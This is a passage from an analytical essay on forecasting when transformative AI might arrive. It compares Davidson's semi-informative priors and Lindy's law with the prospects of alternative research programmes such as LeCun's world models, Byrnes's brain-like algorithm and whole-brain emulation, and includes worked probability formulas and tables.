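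$$1 - \frac{369}{370}\times\frac{370}{371}\times\cdots\times\frac{442}{443} = \frac{74}{443} \approx 17\%.$$

A first-trial probability of 1/1000 would give 6%, and 1/100 would give 30%. Using the 75-year median from Davidson's list of scientific goals would give 34%. He went lower partly because the list contains only fields that succeeded.

Seventy years of failure lowered the yearly chance of TAI only from 1/300 to 1/370, or by about a fifth. Someone who thinks TAI very unlikely this century therefore can't justify that view by past failure alone. They must have expected, before anyone tried to build it, that it would take many centuries.

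Davidson also tested the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times. Starting in 5000 BC would add thousands of failures, but an ancient year should count for less than a modern one because technology changed so slowly then. When he weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, he got between 139 and 220 extra trials before 1956, which would lower the 17% to between 11% and 13%. Starting in 2000 instead, around when brain-scale computing became affordable, would raise the 17% to 19%.

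### Counting researchers or compute

Researchers presumably have a better chance of success in a year when thousands of them work on AI than in a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI. Each trial then takes more work than the last, so this definition assumes diminishing returns.

To compare this with calendar years, he used the growth of American research as a whole as the normal pace. Its effective number of researchers grew 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. AI research had grown about 11% a year, judging by published papers, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years.

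His other definition was a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. He treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute, based on the same AlexNet study that led Cotra to misjudge algorithmic progress. At that ratio, a year in which compute grows fivefold counts as between seven and eight ordinary years, and a year in which it grows 30% counts as about 1.2.

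The table applies these conversions to the record through 2026, with the largest training run at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Every row uses a first-trial probability of 1/300 for an ordinary year.

| What counts as a trial | Growth from 2027 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | None assumed | 3% | 17% |
| Research | Number of researchers grows 11% a year | 5% | 28% |
| Research | Number of researchers stays constant | 3% | 10% |
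| Compute | Fivefold a year to 2036, then 30% a year | 13% | 23% |
| Compute | 30% a year | 2% | 15% |
| Compute | 30% a year to 2050, then none | 2% | 5% |

Counting inputs instead of calendar years raises the forecast only while the inputs grow quickly. If growth in compute slows to 30% a year, the chance by 2036 drops from 13% to 2%. This is slightly below the calendar-year figure because the rapid growth so far has also added many failed trials. Measured by inputs, the years since 1956 count as about 220 ordinary years.

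Even the rapid-growth rows may give compute too much weight. The exchange rate of five reflects the slower algorithmic progress in the AlexNet study. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI measured more recently, a doubling of research would be worth perhaps eleven doublings of compute, so each doubling of compute would count for less than half as much.

The last row also shows that if the largest training run stops growing, the rule counts no further trials, so the chance of AGI stops rising even if thousands of people go on testing new ideas. That makes sense only if compute drives progress. If scaling fails because an ability is missing, research would be a better unit for counting trials, and the chance of AGI would depend mostly on whether the researchers keep their jobs.

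For his overall forecast, Davidson gave each of the three trial definitions an initial weight of 30% and reserved 10% for AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight towards the assumptions that made the absence of AGI by 2020 least surprising. This gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. More cautious inputs gave 5% by 2100, and more aggressive inputs gave 35%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the central forecast for 2050 at about 11%, so nearly half of the 20% falls between 2050 and 2100.

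These probabilities fall with each year that passes without AGI. Davidson calculated that the 8% would drop to 4.6% if 2025 passed without AGI, and the same adjustment lowers the 20% for 2100 to about 17%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still cites the original 8% as the outside view, alongside Cotra's median of 2052.

### Lindy's law and the next paradigm

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander used an equally simple rule to make a much more optimistic forecast. He was responding to people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He accepted for the sake of argument that it needs one, and asked how big the new paradigm would have to be. An advance as revolutionary as the transformer last came nine years ago, in 2017, and one as revolutionary as modern deep learning, which he dated to 2010, last came sixteen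 years ago.

He then applied Lindy's law, by which things tend to last about as long again as they already have. In a companion post, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he defended it as the default for anyone truly ignorant of a process. His example is a passerby who reads on a sign when a geyser last erupted. If that was 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is unlikely, because the passerby would have to have arrived at the very end of an enormous cycle. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

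More exactly, suppose you arrive at a random point in the wait between two events, and $T$ years have already passed. The share of the wait that lies behind you is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The event comes within $t$ more years if that share is greater than $T/(T+t)$, so

$$P(\text{event within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{T+t}.$$

The chance reaches a quarter when $t$ is a third of $T$. That gives three years for an advance like the transformer and a little over five for one like deep learning. Many people who trust scaling expect AGI at about that time anyway. Alexander concluded that needing a new paradigm is no reason to think AGI is far off.

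He didn't extend the formula to 2100, but with 74 years left, it gives an 89% chance (74/83) of another advance like the transformer and an 82% chance (74/90) of one like deep learning. If the event is TAI itself and the wait so far is the 70 years since Dartmouth, the chance is 51% (74/144). The differences come entirely from the choice of event.

The 51% from Lindy's law is also three times the 17% from Davidson's rule, even though both use the same 70 years of failure. Lindy's law is nearly identical to Laplace's rule, which gives 74/145, or 51%. The difference therefore comes entirely from the first-trial probability, which is 1/2 in Laplace's rule and 1/300 in Davidson's. Anyone who accepts 51% for TAI by 2100 on the basis of Laplace's rule should also accept that the Dartmouth researchers had an even chance of succeeding within a year.

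### How far to trust the law

Davidson warned against this kind of reasoning five years earlier. His example was a building that has stood for a month. We shouldn't expect it to come down within another month, because we know buildings usually last longer. Similarly, in 2018, one year after the transformer, the law would have implied even odds of an equally large advance by 2019.

The geyser argument also assumes that you arrive at a random moment. But people ask about the next paradigm when the latest one is most successful, which is often soon after it appeared.

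Davidson fixes this by adding a prior expectation. If you would have guessed, before the transformer, that such advances come about 20 years apart, the formula becomes $t/(20+9+t)$. The chance within three years then falls from 25% to 9%, while the chance by 2100 falls only from 89% to 72%.

Alexander's own list of landmarks offers a rough test of the law. The list goes from the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 directly to modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, after a nine-year wait, the law would have given even odds of a comparable advance by 1985. It would also have given a 21% chance that the advance would take until 2010 or later, so the long gap hardly refutes the law, but it shows how far the wait can run past the even-odds date. Others would add the popularisation of backpropagation, the standard method of training networks, in 1986, which would cut the wait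 after 1967 from 43 years to 19.

There is a further ambiguity in what "about as long again" means. In the formula above, $T$ is the median remaining wait, and the average is infinite because a few waits are extremely long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) instead takes the average remaining lifetime as proportional to age and derives a steeper curve. Both versions fit

$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{v},$$

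where $v = 1$ gives Alexander's version and $v = 2$ makes the average remaining wait equal to $T$. Davidson's rule also approaches this formula after many failures, with $v$ as the number of virtual successes. For TAI by 2100 after a 70-year wait, $v = 2$ gives 76%, and the half a virtual success that Davidson considered plausible gives 30%. An assumption that most people would never notice therefore moves the forecast by 46 points.

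### From a discovery to TAI

An advance still has to be developed into a working technology. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander argues that companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. If somebody found a new paradigm in 2030, any leading developer willing to commit to it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. If scaling stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while developers tried proposals they already had, and then scaling would resume where it had stopped.

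The point about data centres holds if the discovery comes soon and the method suits existing chips. It is weaker for a discovery in 2060, when today's chips will be obsolete, or after a crash in which developers lose their funding. The delay makes little difference to a forecast to 2100. Adding five years to the wait for an advance like deep learning lowers the chance of one by then from 82% to 81%, and adding 25 years lowers it to 75%.

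Cheap compute may help more by widening the search for a new paradigm. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* estimated that 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, perhaps as much computing as a brain does in a lifetime, costs about $200,000 and should cost about $30,000 in five years. Small groups could then afford many experiments at that scale. The commenter thought that cheaper compute and the growth in AI research shouldn't by themselves raise the probability of AGI within ten years above about 25%, but that the case is stronger if a new paradigm can build on language models.

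Expecting the confusion to last only a few months seems far too optimistic as a general rule. Reasoning training did arrive about that quickly, but it was a fairly small change. An advance on the scale of deep learning might take decades, and the law itself implies a wait that long in a large share of cases.

A bigger gap in the argument is that one advance may not be enough for TAI. Alexander lists six landmarks, and none of them has led to TAI. If an advance like deep learning has a 50% chance of being sufficient, the 82% falls to 41%, and at 25% it falls to about 21%. Later advances could make up some of the difference.

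Davidson worked out what happens if several independent breakthroughs are still needed. He used Laplace's generous 50% chance of success in the first year and assumed that people had been working on each breakthrough since 1956.

| Breakthroughs still missing in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Missing breakthroughs nearly rule out AGI in the short run but leave a fair chance over a century. These figures are pessimistic because they assume the problems are independent. Under that assumption, we would learn nothing from solving 997 of 1,000 problems about how hard the remaining three are, but in practice one discovery often makes the next easier.

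Ideas may also get harder to find, so the next paradigm may take longer than the last. Alexander replies that fields add researchers over time, which has usually kept the time between advances about constant, and that AI systems will soon add to the workforce. This is reasonable while the field is growing, but investors would be most likely to cut research if scaling failed. With a constant workforce, Davidson's rule gives a 10% chance by 2100 instead of 28%.

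### Is invention a series of lottery tickets?

Davidson's rule treats every trial as having the same unknown chance of success. One reader commenting on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer, called this worthless as a model of invention. Ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb, because they lacked the materials and theory it depends on. Once those were ready, success went from impossible to almost inevitable. On this view, it makes no sense to speak of a first trial, let alone to give it a probability that determines the chances of all the others.

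Another reader answered with Edison, who tried thousands of plant materials as filaments, each with about the same small chance of working. The critic replied that this was only the final stage of a much longer effort, which seems right. A constant chance fairly describes a search once everything else is in place. Nobody can be sure whether AI in 2026 has reached that stage or still lacks prerequisites, as electric lighting did in the eighteenth century. A failure of scaling would make the latter more plausible.

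Davidson defends his approach by arguing that the shape of the model matters less than it appears to. He simulated versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so that early success is almost impossible. When he held the chance of AGI within the first 100 years fixed, these versions gave estimates within a factor of two of the simple rule's after about 50 years of effort. The estimates are close because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps are left, and it could be only one. Somebody who knew that several remained would have to give a much lower probability, as the table of missing breakthroughs shows.

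A single percentage also does not show how little anyone knows. You would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin you know is fair and for a coin whose bias is unknown, but ten tails in a row should change your estimate only for the second coin. Davidson's 20% is much more like the estimate for the second coin. Inputs he considered reasonable gave anything from 5% to 35%, and that range covers only the considerations he thought of. For people deciding how much to prepare for TAI, the upper end may matter more than the middle.

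### The forecasts as yearly rates

These forecasts are easier to compare as hazard rates. The last column of the table gives the constant rate that would produce the same chance of transformative AI over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100. The table also gives each forecast's starting and ending rates, because the estimated rate falls with each year that passes without transformative AI.

| Forecast | Chance by 2100 | Rate in 2027 | Rate in 2100 | Equivalent constant rate |
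|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Davidson's rule starting from 1/1000 | 6% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| AGI, Davidson's rule starting from 1/300 | 17% | 0.27% | 0.23% | 0.25% |
| AGI, Davidson's rule starting from 1/100 | 30% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| TAI, Lindy's law with a 70-year wait | 51% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| An advance like deep learning, Lindy's law | 82% | 5.9% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| An advance like the transformer, Lindy's law | 89% | 10% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

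The three Lindy forecasts differ mainly over the next two decades. They are close together by 2100 because the 74 further years of waiting would outweigh most of the original difference. The commenter's forecast of 25% within ten years is equivalent to 2.8% a year, which is similar to the rate in the Lindy forecasts for a new paradigm.

All the rates for TAI or AGI are far below the 16% a year that the odds from 80,000 Hours imply for 2027 to 2029. This is expected, because Davidson's isolated forecaster knows nothing about language models. With AI now completing tasks that take a skilled person a day, 0.27% would be an absurdly low forecast for 2027. These rates become relevant only if recent progress turns out not to lead anywhere near TAI.

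### What news of a failure should change

Strangely, the forecast from Davidson's rule would hardly change if researchers established that deep learning can't produce TAI, however much is spent on it. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year through 2031, and researchers then establish this. Under the compute definition, those five years add 38 ordinary years of failure to the 220 already on record, so the chance per ordinary year falls by only 7%, from 1/521 to 1/559. Confidence that AGI is impossible wouldn't rise much either. With calendar-year trials, a forecaster who gave impossibility 20% in 1956 would have reached only about 24% by 2026.

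The rule barely moves because it registers only that AGI hasn't arrived. It can't register that the most promising route has closed, so the forecaster has to make that adjustment by hand. If half of the 17% chance by 2100 depended on deep learning, removing that half leaves

$$\frac{0.083}{1-0.083} \approx 9\%.$$

If nine tenths of the forecast probability depends on deep learning scaling, about 2% remains without it. Choosing that share requires an opinion about how AI works, which the method was meant to avoid.

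A failed scaling effort would also leave behind researchers, chips and AI systems, which should raise the estimate somewhat. If these kept effective research growing 11% a year, the rule would give 28% by 2100 before any deduction for the closed route. Taking away half of that in the same way leaves about 16%, close to the starting estimate.

Under Lindy's law, the relevant wait depends on what failed. A shortage of compute or data isn't evidence about paradigms, so it wouldn't affect the calculation. If language models reached a limit but other kinds of deep learning still looked promising, the natural wait to use would be the nine years since the transformer. If deep learning as a whole failed, the sixteen-year wait would be more relevant. If the missing ability were one that no advance since 1956 had brought closer, the 70-year wait would be the fairest comparison, and the event to wait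 for would be TAI itself.

A late failure would also leave less time before 2100. If the limits of deep learning became clear only at the end of 2035, the chance of an equally large advance by 2100 would be 65/90, or 72%, instead of 82%. The chance of TAI itself would be 65/144, or 45%, and that still assumes even odds of TAI in the first year, at Dartmouth. Davidson's rule, which starts from a first-year chance of 1/300, would give 15%.

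## The brain and rival research programmes

If deep learning does not scale, the forecast should fall by an amount that depends on what other routes to TAI exist. The human brain is the main reason to expect at least one. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts and can learn almost any job, so some physical process produces general intelligence. A machine could carry out that process unless it needs something only living tissue can do.

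### What the brain proves

If scaling failed, the brain would be a strong reason to blame the method rather than conclude that AGI is impossible. It also supports assigning a very low probability to AGI being impossible, as Davidson did when he gave it 10%.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the brain also shows that the method is fairly simple. People have only about 25,000 genes, which must specify the whole body as well as the brain. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet people have used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which it evolved for. One objection is that genes work only inside cells that can already read them, so part of the design may lie outside the genome. A simple method can also be very hard to find.

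We cannot infer from the brain's example when transformative AI will arrive. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how the Sun fuses hydrogen, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station. People had always known from birds that flight was possible, but that did not help them predict that the first powered aeroplane would fly in 1903. How soon the brain's example becomes useful depends on how hard it is to discover the brain's method or find a substitute, and researchers in the rival programmes disagree about that.

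### New ideas within deep learning

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a relatively broad consensus that today's recipe of pretraining, fine-tuning and longer reasoning won't reach AGI. They expect some of the missing pieces, such as better memory and learning on the job, to come from developing current methods further. They class entirely new architectures and training procedures as paradigm shifts, which they consider nearly impossible to forecast. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AGI may need one or two big innovations. According to *AGI, ASI, A*I*, he divides the company's effort about equally between scaling and innovation.

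Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the deep-learning boom and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, wants to change the least. In November 2025 he told Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that the age of scaling had lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research was returning. He didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people: what they learn in one setting helps them less in another. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. The second will probably have the better career, but today's models resemble the first. Companies may make this worse by choosing training tasks that look like the benchmarks they want to do well on. Models have improved a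 great deal since that interview, but much of the improvement is in programming and mathematics, where such tasks are easiest to produce, so it doesn't show whether he is still right.

One remedy Sutskever discussed was a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it ends. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and that grade applies to every step. With a good value function, a model could learn from giving up on a bad approach halfway through, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong. But Sutskever thought a value function would only save compute, because a model could learn the same things more slowly without one.

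He didn't explain how he would fix generalisation itself. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and disclosed little about its work. He expects AI that learns like a person and then becomes superhuman to arrive in five to twenty years, between 2030 and 2045. Without a published method or result, outsiders can judge only by his track record.

### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun would keep neural networks but stop relying on text. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that he left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and that his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion. He considers large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He argues, in Sarma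 and colleagues' summary, that these models have no internal model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no ability to plan.

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let $x$ be a video clip, $y$ the clip that follows, and $a$ an action taken in between. An encoder $E$ turns each clip into a list of numbers that summarises it, and a predictor $P$ tries to get from the first summary to the second. Training reduces the error

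$$\lVert P(E(x),a) - E(y)\rVert^{2}.$$

Because the network predicts a summary instead of the picture itself, it can learn where a car is heading without predicting how every leaf behind it will move. To plan, the system predicts the results of different actions and picks the one whose result is closest to the goal. The main difficulty is that the network can reduce its error to zero by giving every clip the same summary, so developers have to add something to the training that prevents this.

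In 2025, LeCun's group at Meta trained a JEPA model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan simple movements, such as moving a cup, for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. Tech Times reports that preprints from his circle in May 2026 supported JEPA's training target but also showed that current models are brittle. Nobody has shown that JEPA can plan over weeks or months, as running a research project would require.

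LeCun likes to compare language models with small children. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry around two million bytes a second, the child has seen

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times (2\times10^{6}) \approx 10^{14}\ \text{bytes},$$

which is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. The comparison exaggerates how much the child learns from sight, since one second of vision is mostly a repeat of the last. It does show that developers could get around a shortage of text if they learned to use video well.

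In 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. His networks still learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. His programme could therefore succeed even if language models failed, unless they failed because of gradient descent.

### Marcus and symbolic reasoning

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols. Algebra software can apply the rule $x + y = y + x$ to any two numbers. A neural network has to learn the rule from examples and may go wrong on numbers unlike those it was trained on. In a hybrid, the network would handle perception and generate ideas, and the symbolic part would do the reasoning that has to be exact.

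In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from mathematical olympiads by combining a language model with a symbolic program. The language model suggested extra points and lines to draw, and the symbolic program deduced what followed from them. More recently, Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. If a language model with a proof checker counts as a hybrid, then Marcus's hybrid approach is already working, though it adds to scaling rather than replacing it.

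Rules are much harder to supply outside mathematics and programming. No program can check a business plan the way Lean checks a proof. Earlier researchers tried writing down everyday knowledge by hand. Sarma and colleagues note that the most ambitious such project, Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade, but it didn't lead to general intelligence. They class Marcus among the more sceptical people, whose views tend to imply AGI in the 2050s or later.

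### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

Byrnes, who works at the Astera Institute, expects a different learning algorithm to replace language models. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, describes this algorithm as actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another estimates how well they will turn out. The system would also plan using its own model of the world.

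Byrnes means the algorithm in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers of neurons. He thinks these units start in a random state and learn everything from vision to mathematics in roughly the same way. Nobody knows how they do it. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories, and have built only toy simulations based on them.

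Byrnes thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating human writing, which works quickly but can't take them beyond what humans already know. He imagines sealing millions of them in a virtual world for thousands of years with no new data. People in a similar position invented language, science and the world economy. Byrnes doubts that language models would, because he thinks they can't keep building new concepts on earlier new ones. A model can hold a new idea in its context window, but its weights stay the same, and he expects that retraining it on its own conclusions would gradually lock in its mistakes.

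The recent AI proofs are evidence against a strong version of this view, since they are new knowledge. A weaker version could still be true, because proving a theorem is different from building up a whole field over decades. Byrnes conceded in early 2026 that language models had become more powerful than he would have guessed. He also stopped predicting that they would plateau, and now says that they will never match a brain in some respects.

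His most unusual claim is that the replacement could arrive suddenly and need very little compute. He expects training a human-level system to take a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second each, could do that in

$$\frac{2\times10^{22}}{10\times10^{15}} = 2\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 23\ \text{days}.$$

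This is about 500,000 times less than Cotra's median for the lifetime hypothesis. A chip shortage would hardly affect this route, and thousands of groups could afford to try it.

Byrnes also thinks that once such a system does anything impressive, superintelligence would follow within two years, after at most about 30 person-years of further research. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting it well past that level took little extra work. Language models, by contrast, start with human knowledge and are harder to push beyond it. If he is right, forecasters would have almost no benchmark results to warn them and could infer little from a lack of visible progress.

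The compute estimate depends on his views about which calculations the brain performs, and few people share those views. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion or so synapses would take 100 terabytes, several thousand times the memory of the gaming card that he thinks could run the system. His estimate can be right only if most of that detail is unnecessary.

A sudden advance would also be historically unusual. Byrnes accepts that very profitable technologies rarely appear long after they become possible, but he lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He adds that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. However, the recent AI proofs are evidence against his expectation that today's AI will remain an ordinary research tool, like programming software.

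Some people who have worked on models of the brain think the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that language models lack equivalents of the older structures beneath it, which deal with motivation and reward. If they are right, AGI might be a language model with something added, which would be a much smaller change than Byrnes expects.

In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the new paradigm would take 5 to 25 years, or until roughly 2030 to 2050. He pointed out that language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. These examples show that a field can move fast once it has the right idea, but not how long it takes to get the idea, which Byrnes says nobody knows.

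### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation would avoid the need to understand intelligence. In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed scanning a brain in fine detail, using the scan to work out how its neurons connect and behave, and simulating them on a computer. Nobody knows how detailed the simulation would have to be, and the computing power required depends on this. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating individual neurons firing would take about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, which they expected to be affordable on a $1 million computer by 2019. Modelling each neuron's detailed electrical behaviour would take about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per second, which they expected to be affordable at the same price in 2033.

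Scanning has proved a larger obstacle than computing. In 1986, researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024, the FlyWire project published one for an adult fruit fly with about 139,000, which means the number of neurons mapped doubled every 4.3 years on average. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, which is another 19 doublings, so a human connectome would arrive in about 2107 at the same pace and in about 2065 at twice that pace. A 2025 map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with around 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses, suggests that the faster pace is realistic, but a human brain is more than a million times larger.

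Emulating a brain also takes more than a connectome. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not exactly how strongly they affect each other, how those effects change with learning, or what the chemicals that spread between neurons do. Researchers have used the fly's wiring to predict which neurons take part in feeding, but they have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still can't reproduce all of its behaviour.

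Even partial success at brain emulation could help AI researchers. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, compares this to animal breeding. Breeders can get good results without understanding genetics because they start with animals that already function. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if researchers could modify and recombine emulated brains instead of starting with networks trained from scratch.

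### Which routes would survive

The table sorts the programmes by how much of deep learning they keep.

| Route | What it keeps | If language models fail | If gradient-trained networks fail | Date its advocates give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Nearly everything, with better generalisation | Probably survives | Fails | 2030–2045 |
| LeCun | Networks trained by gradient descent, mainly on video | Survives | Fails | Several years to a decade from 2024, perhaps much longer |
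| Marcus | Networks for perception and suggestions | Survives | Needs something to replace the networks | No firm date |
| Byrnes | Learning from experience, by an unknown algorithm | Survives | Survives if the cortex learns in some other way | 2030–2050 |
| Whole-brain emulation | Nothing, except as a tool for reading scans | Survives | Survives | No firm date |

Most of these routes would therefore remain open if language models failed, but only the two modelled on the brain would remain if gradient-trained networks failed in general. Those two have achieved the least so far. The broader failure seems less likely, because gradient descent works on images, games, proteins and robots as well as text.

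The prospects of these programmes also depend on how scaling fails. A severe shortage of compute would hurt LeCun's and Sutskever's programmes, because their networks also do better with more of it, but it would barely affect Byrnes's. If a single ability were missing, the most promising route would be whichever one supplied it. World models, for example, would be a natural response to poor physical understanding, but they might not improve poor judgement about research.

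These programmes are cheap by the industry's standards. AMI Labs and Safe Superintelligence have raised about $4 billion between them, less than half a percent of what companies spend on AI chips and data centres in a year. Investors could keep paying for research on that scale even after a crash, unless they lost faith in AI altogether. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to pursue paradigm shifts harder if scaling hits a ceiling. Total funding for AI could therefore fall while a larger share of it goes to new ideas.

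### When ideas have to come in order

Benson-Tilsen gives the best argument that AGI could still take most of the century. He thinks it needs several more major ideas about intelligence, comparable to gradient descent or the idea of a universal computer, and that many of them depend on earlier ones. Hiring more people barely speeds up work that has to be done in sequence, especially if most of them are scaling or adjusting existing methods.

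He is also wary of the claim that AI needs "just" one more thing, such as memory or self-play. AlphaZero did learn from self-play without human data, but its self-play is much poorer than children's play or the competition through which animals evolved, so having one version of an idea doesn't mean having the version that matters. The absence of a known obstacle also doesn't mean that AGI is close, just as the absence of a known flaw doesn't mean a bridge will stand if nobody has designed it to.

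He suggested modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for several events to happen one after another. If $k$ ideas are missing and each takes an average of $\tau$ years once the previous one is in place, the chance of having them all within $t$ years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/\tau}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{(t/\tau)^{j}}{j!}.$$

The table applies this from the start of 2027, with invented values for the number of ideas and the time each one takes.

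| Ideas still missing | By 2050, at 15 years each | By 2100, at 15 years each | By 2100, at 30 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99% | 92% |
| 3 | 22% | 87% | 45% |
| 5 | 2% | 55% | 10% |
| 8 | Under 0.1% | 13% | 0.4% |

Someone who thinks AGI depends on three missing ideas can be quite confident that it won't come before 2050 and still think it likely by 2100. If five or more ideas are missing, the forecast for 2100 depends mainly on how long each idea takes, and nobody has good evidence about that.

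Benson-Tilsen guessed a 3% to 10% chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years and another 40% to 45% over the following 45 years, with a median of about 2075. His total over the 60 years is close to what the formula gives for four or five ideas at 15 years each. He wrote before reasoning models existed and said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take. The recent AI proofs should move his estimate somewhat earlier, because finding difficult ideas was the step he thought people couldn't speed up. But a proof usually answers a question somebody has already posed, and the ideas he has in mind would also require finding the right question.

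### Multiplying the steps

A forecast can also be low because many things must go right. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) divided the path into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. Under their demanding standard, AI would have to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies would have to be using it on a large scale by 2043.

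| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Find the algorithms | 60% |
| Find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Run it for under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Expand chip and power production enormously | 46% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid delays caused by AI itself | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% |
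| Avoid derailment by a severe depression | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Most of this pessimism has little to do with whether researchers can find a method. The 60% probability for algorithms is equivalent to about 4.5% a year over 20 years, far above the rates from Davidson's rule. But it includes the chance that scaling itself supplies the algorithms, so it isn't an estimate of what happens after scaling fails.

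The lowest number, 16% for running costs, is based on an estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure. If a reader accepts Carlsmith's estimate and raises that step to 90%, and also raises the learning step to 90%, the total becomes 5%. Leaving out the robot step, which some kinds of TAI wouldn't need, brings it to about 8%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted that readers who entered their own numbers would find it hard to get above 10%, and they admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer.

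One critic replied that the steps aren't really separate hurdles, because doing unusually well on one can make up for doing badly on another. Better algorithms can compensate for expensive chips, for instance. AI that could automate research would also help design the robots and factories, so it wouldn't need to master physical work first. The critic compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average. Requiring each of the five to be above its own average gives

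$$(1/2)^{5} \approx 3\%,$$

when the right answer for five independent, normally distributed quantities is 50%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had used conditional probabilities throughout and kept the steps general enough to cover different kinds of AI. They assumed, for example, that companies would build chip factories much faster if AGI already existed. Their approach accounts for steps that become easier once earlier ones succeed, but it works less well for cases where a step fails and the project succeeds anyway, such as when expensive AI automates research and then lowers its own cost.

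Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate depends as much on its 2043 deadline as on multiplying probabilities. War, regulation or a depression could easily delay transformative AI past 2043, but a delay of ten or twenty years would usually still leave decades before 2100. They themselves expected much higher probabilities after 2043.

Counting alternative routes can overstate the chance of TAI. If each of the five programmes independently had a 20% chance of producing TAI by 2100, the probability that at least one succeeded would be $1 - 0.8^{5}$, or 67%. If gradient-trained networks failed and only Byrnes's algorithm and emulation were left, it would drop to 36%. But the programmes aren't independent. If general intelligence takes many small mechanisms rather than one simple algorithm, nearly all the programmes would be less likely to succeed, and the chance that at least one does would be lower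 than these figures.

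## Surveys of experts and forecasters

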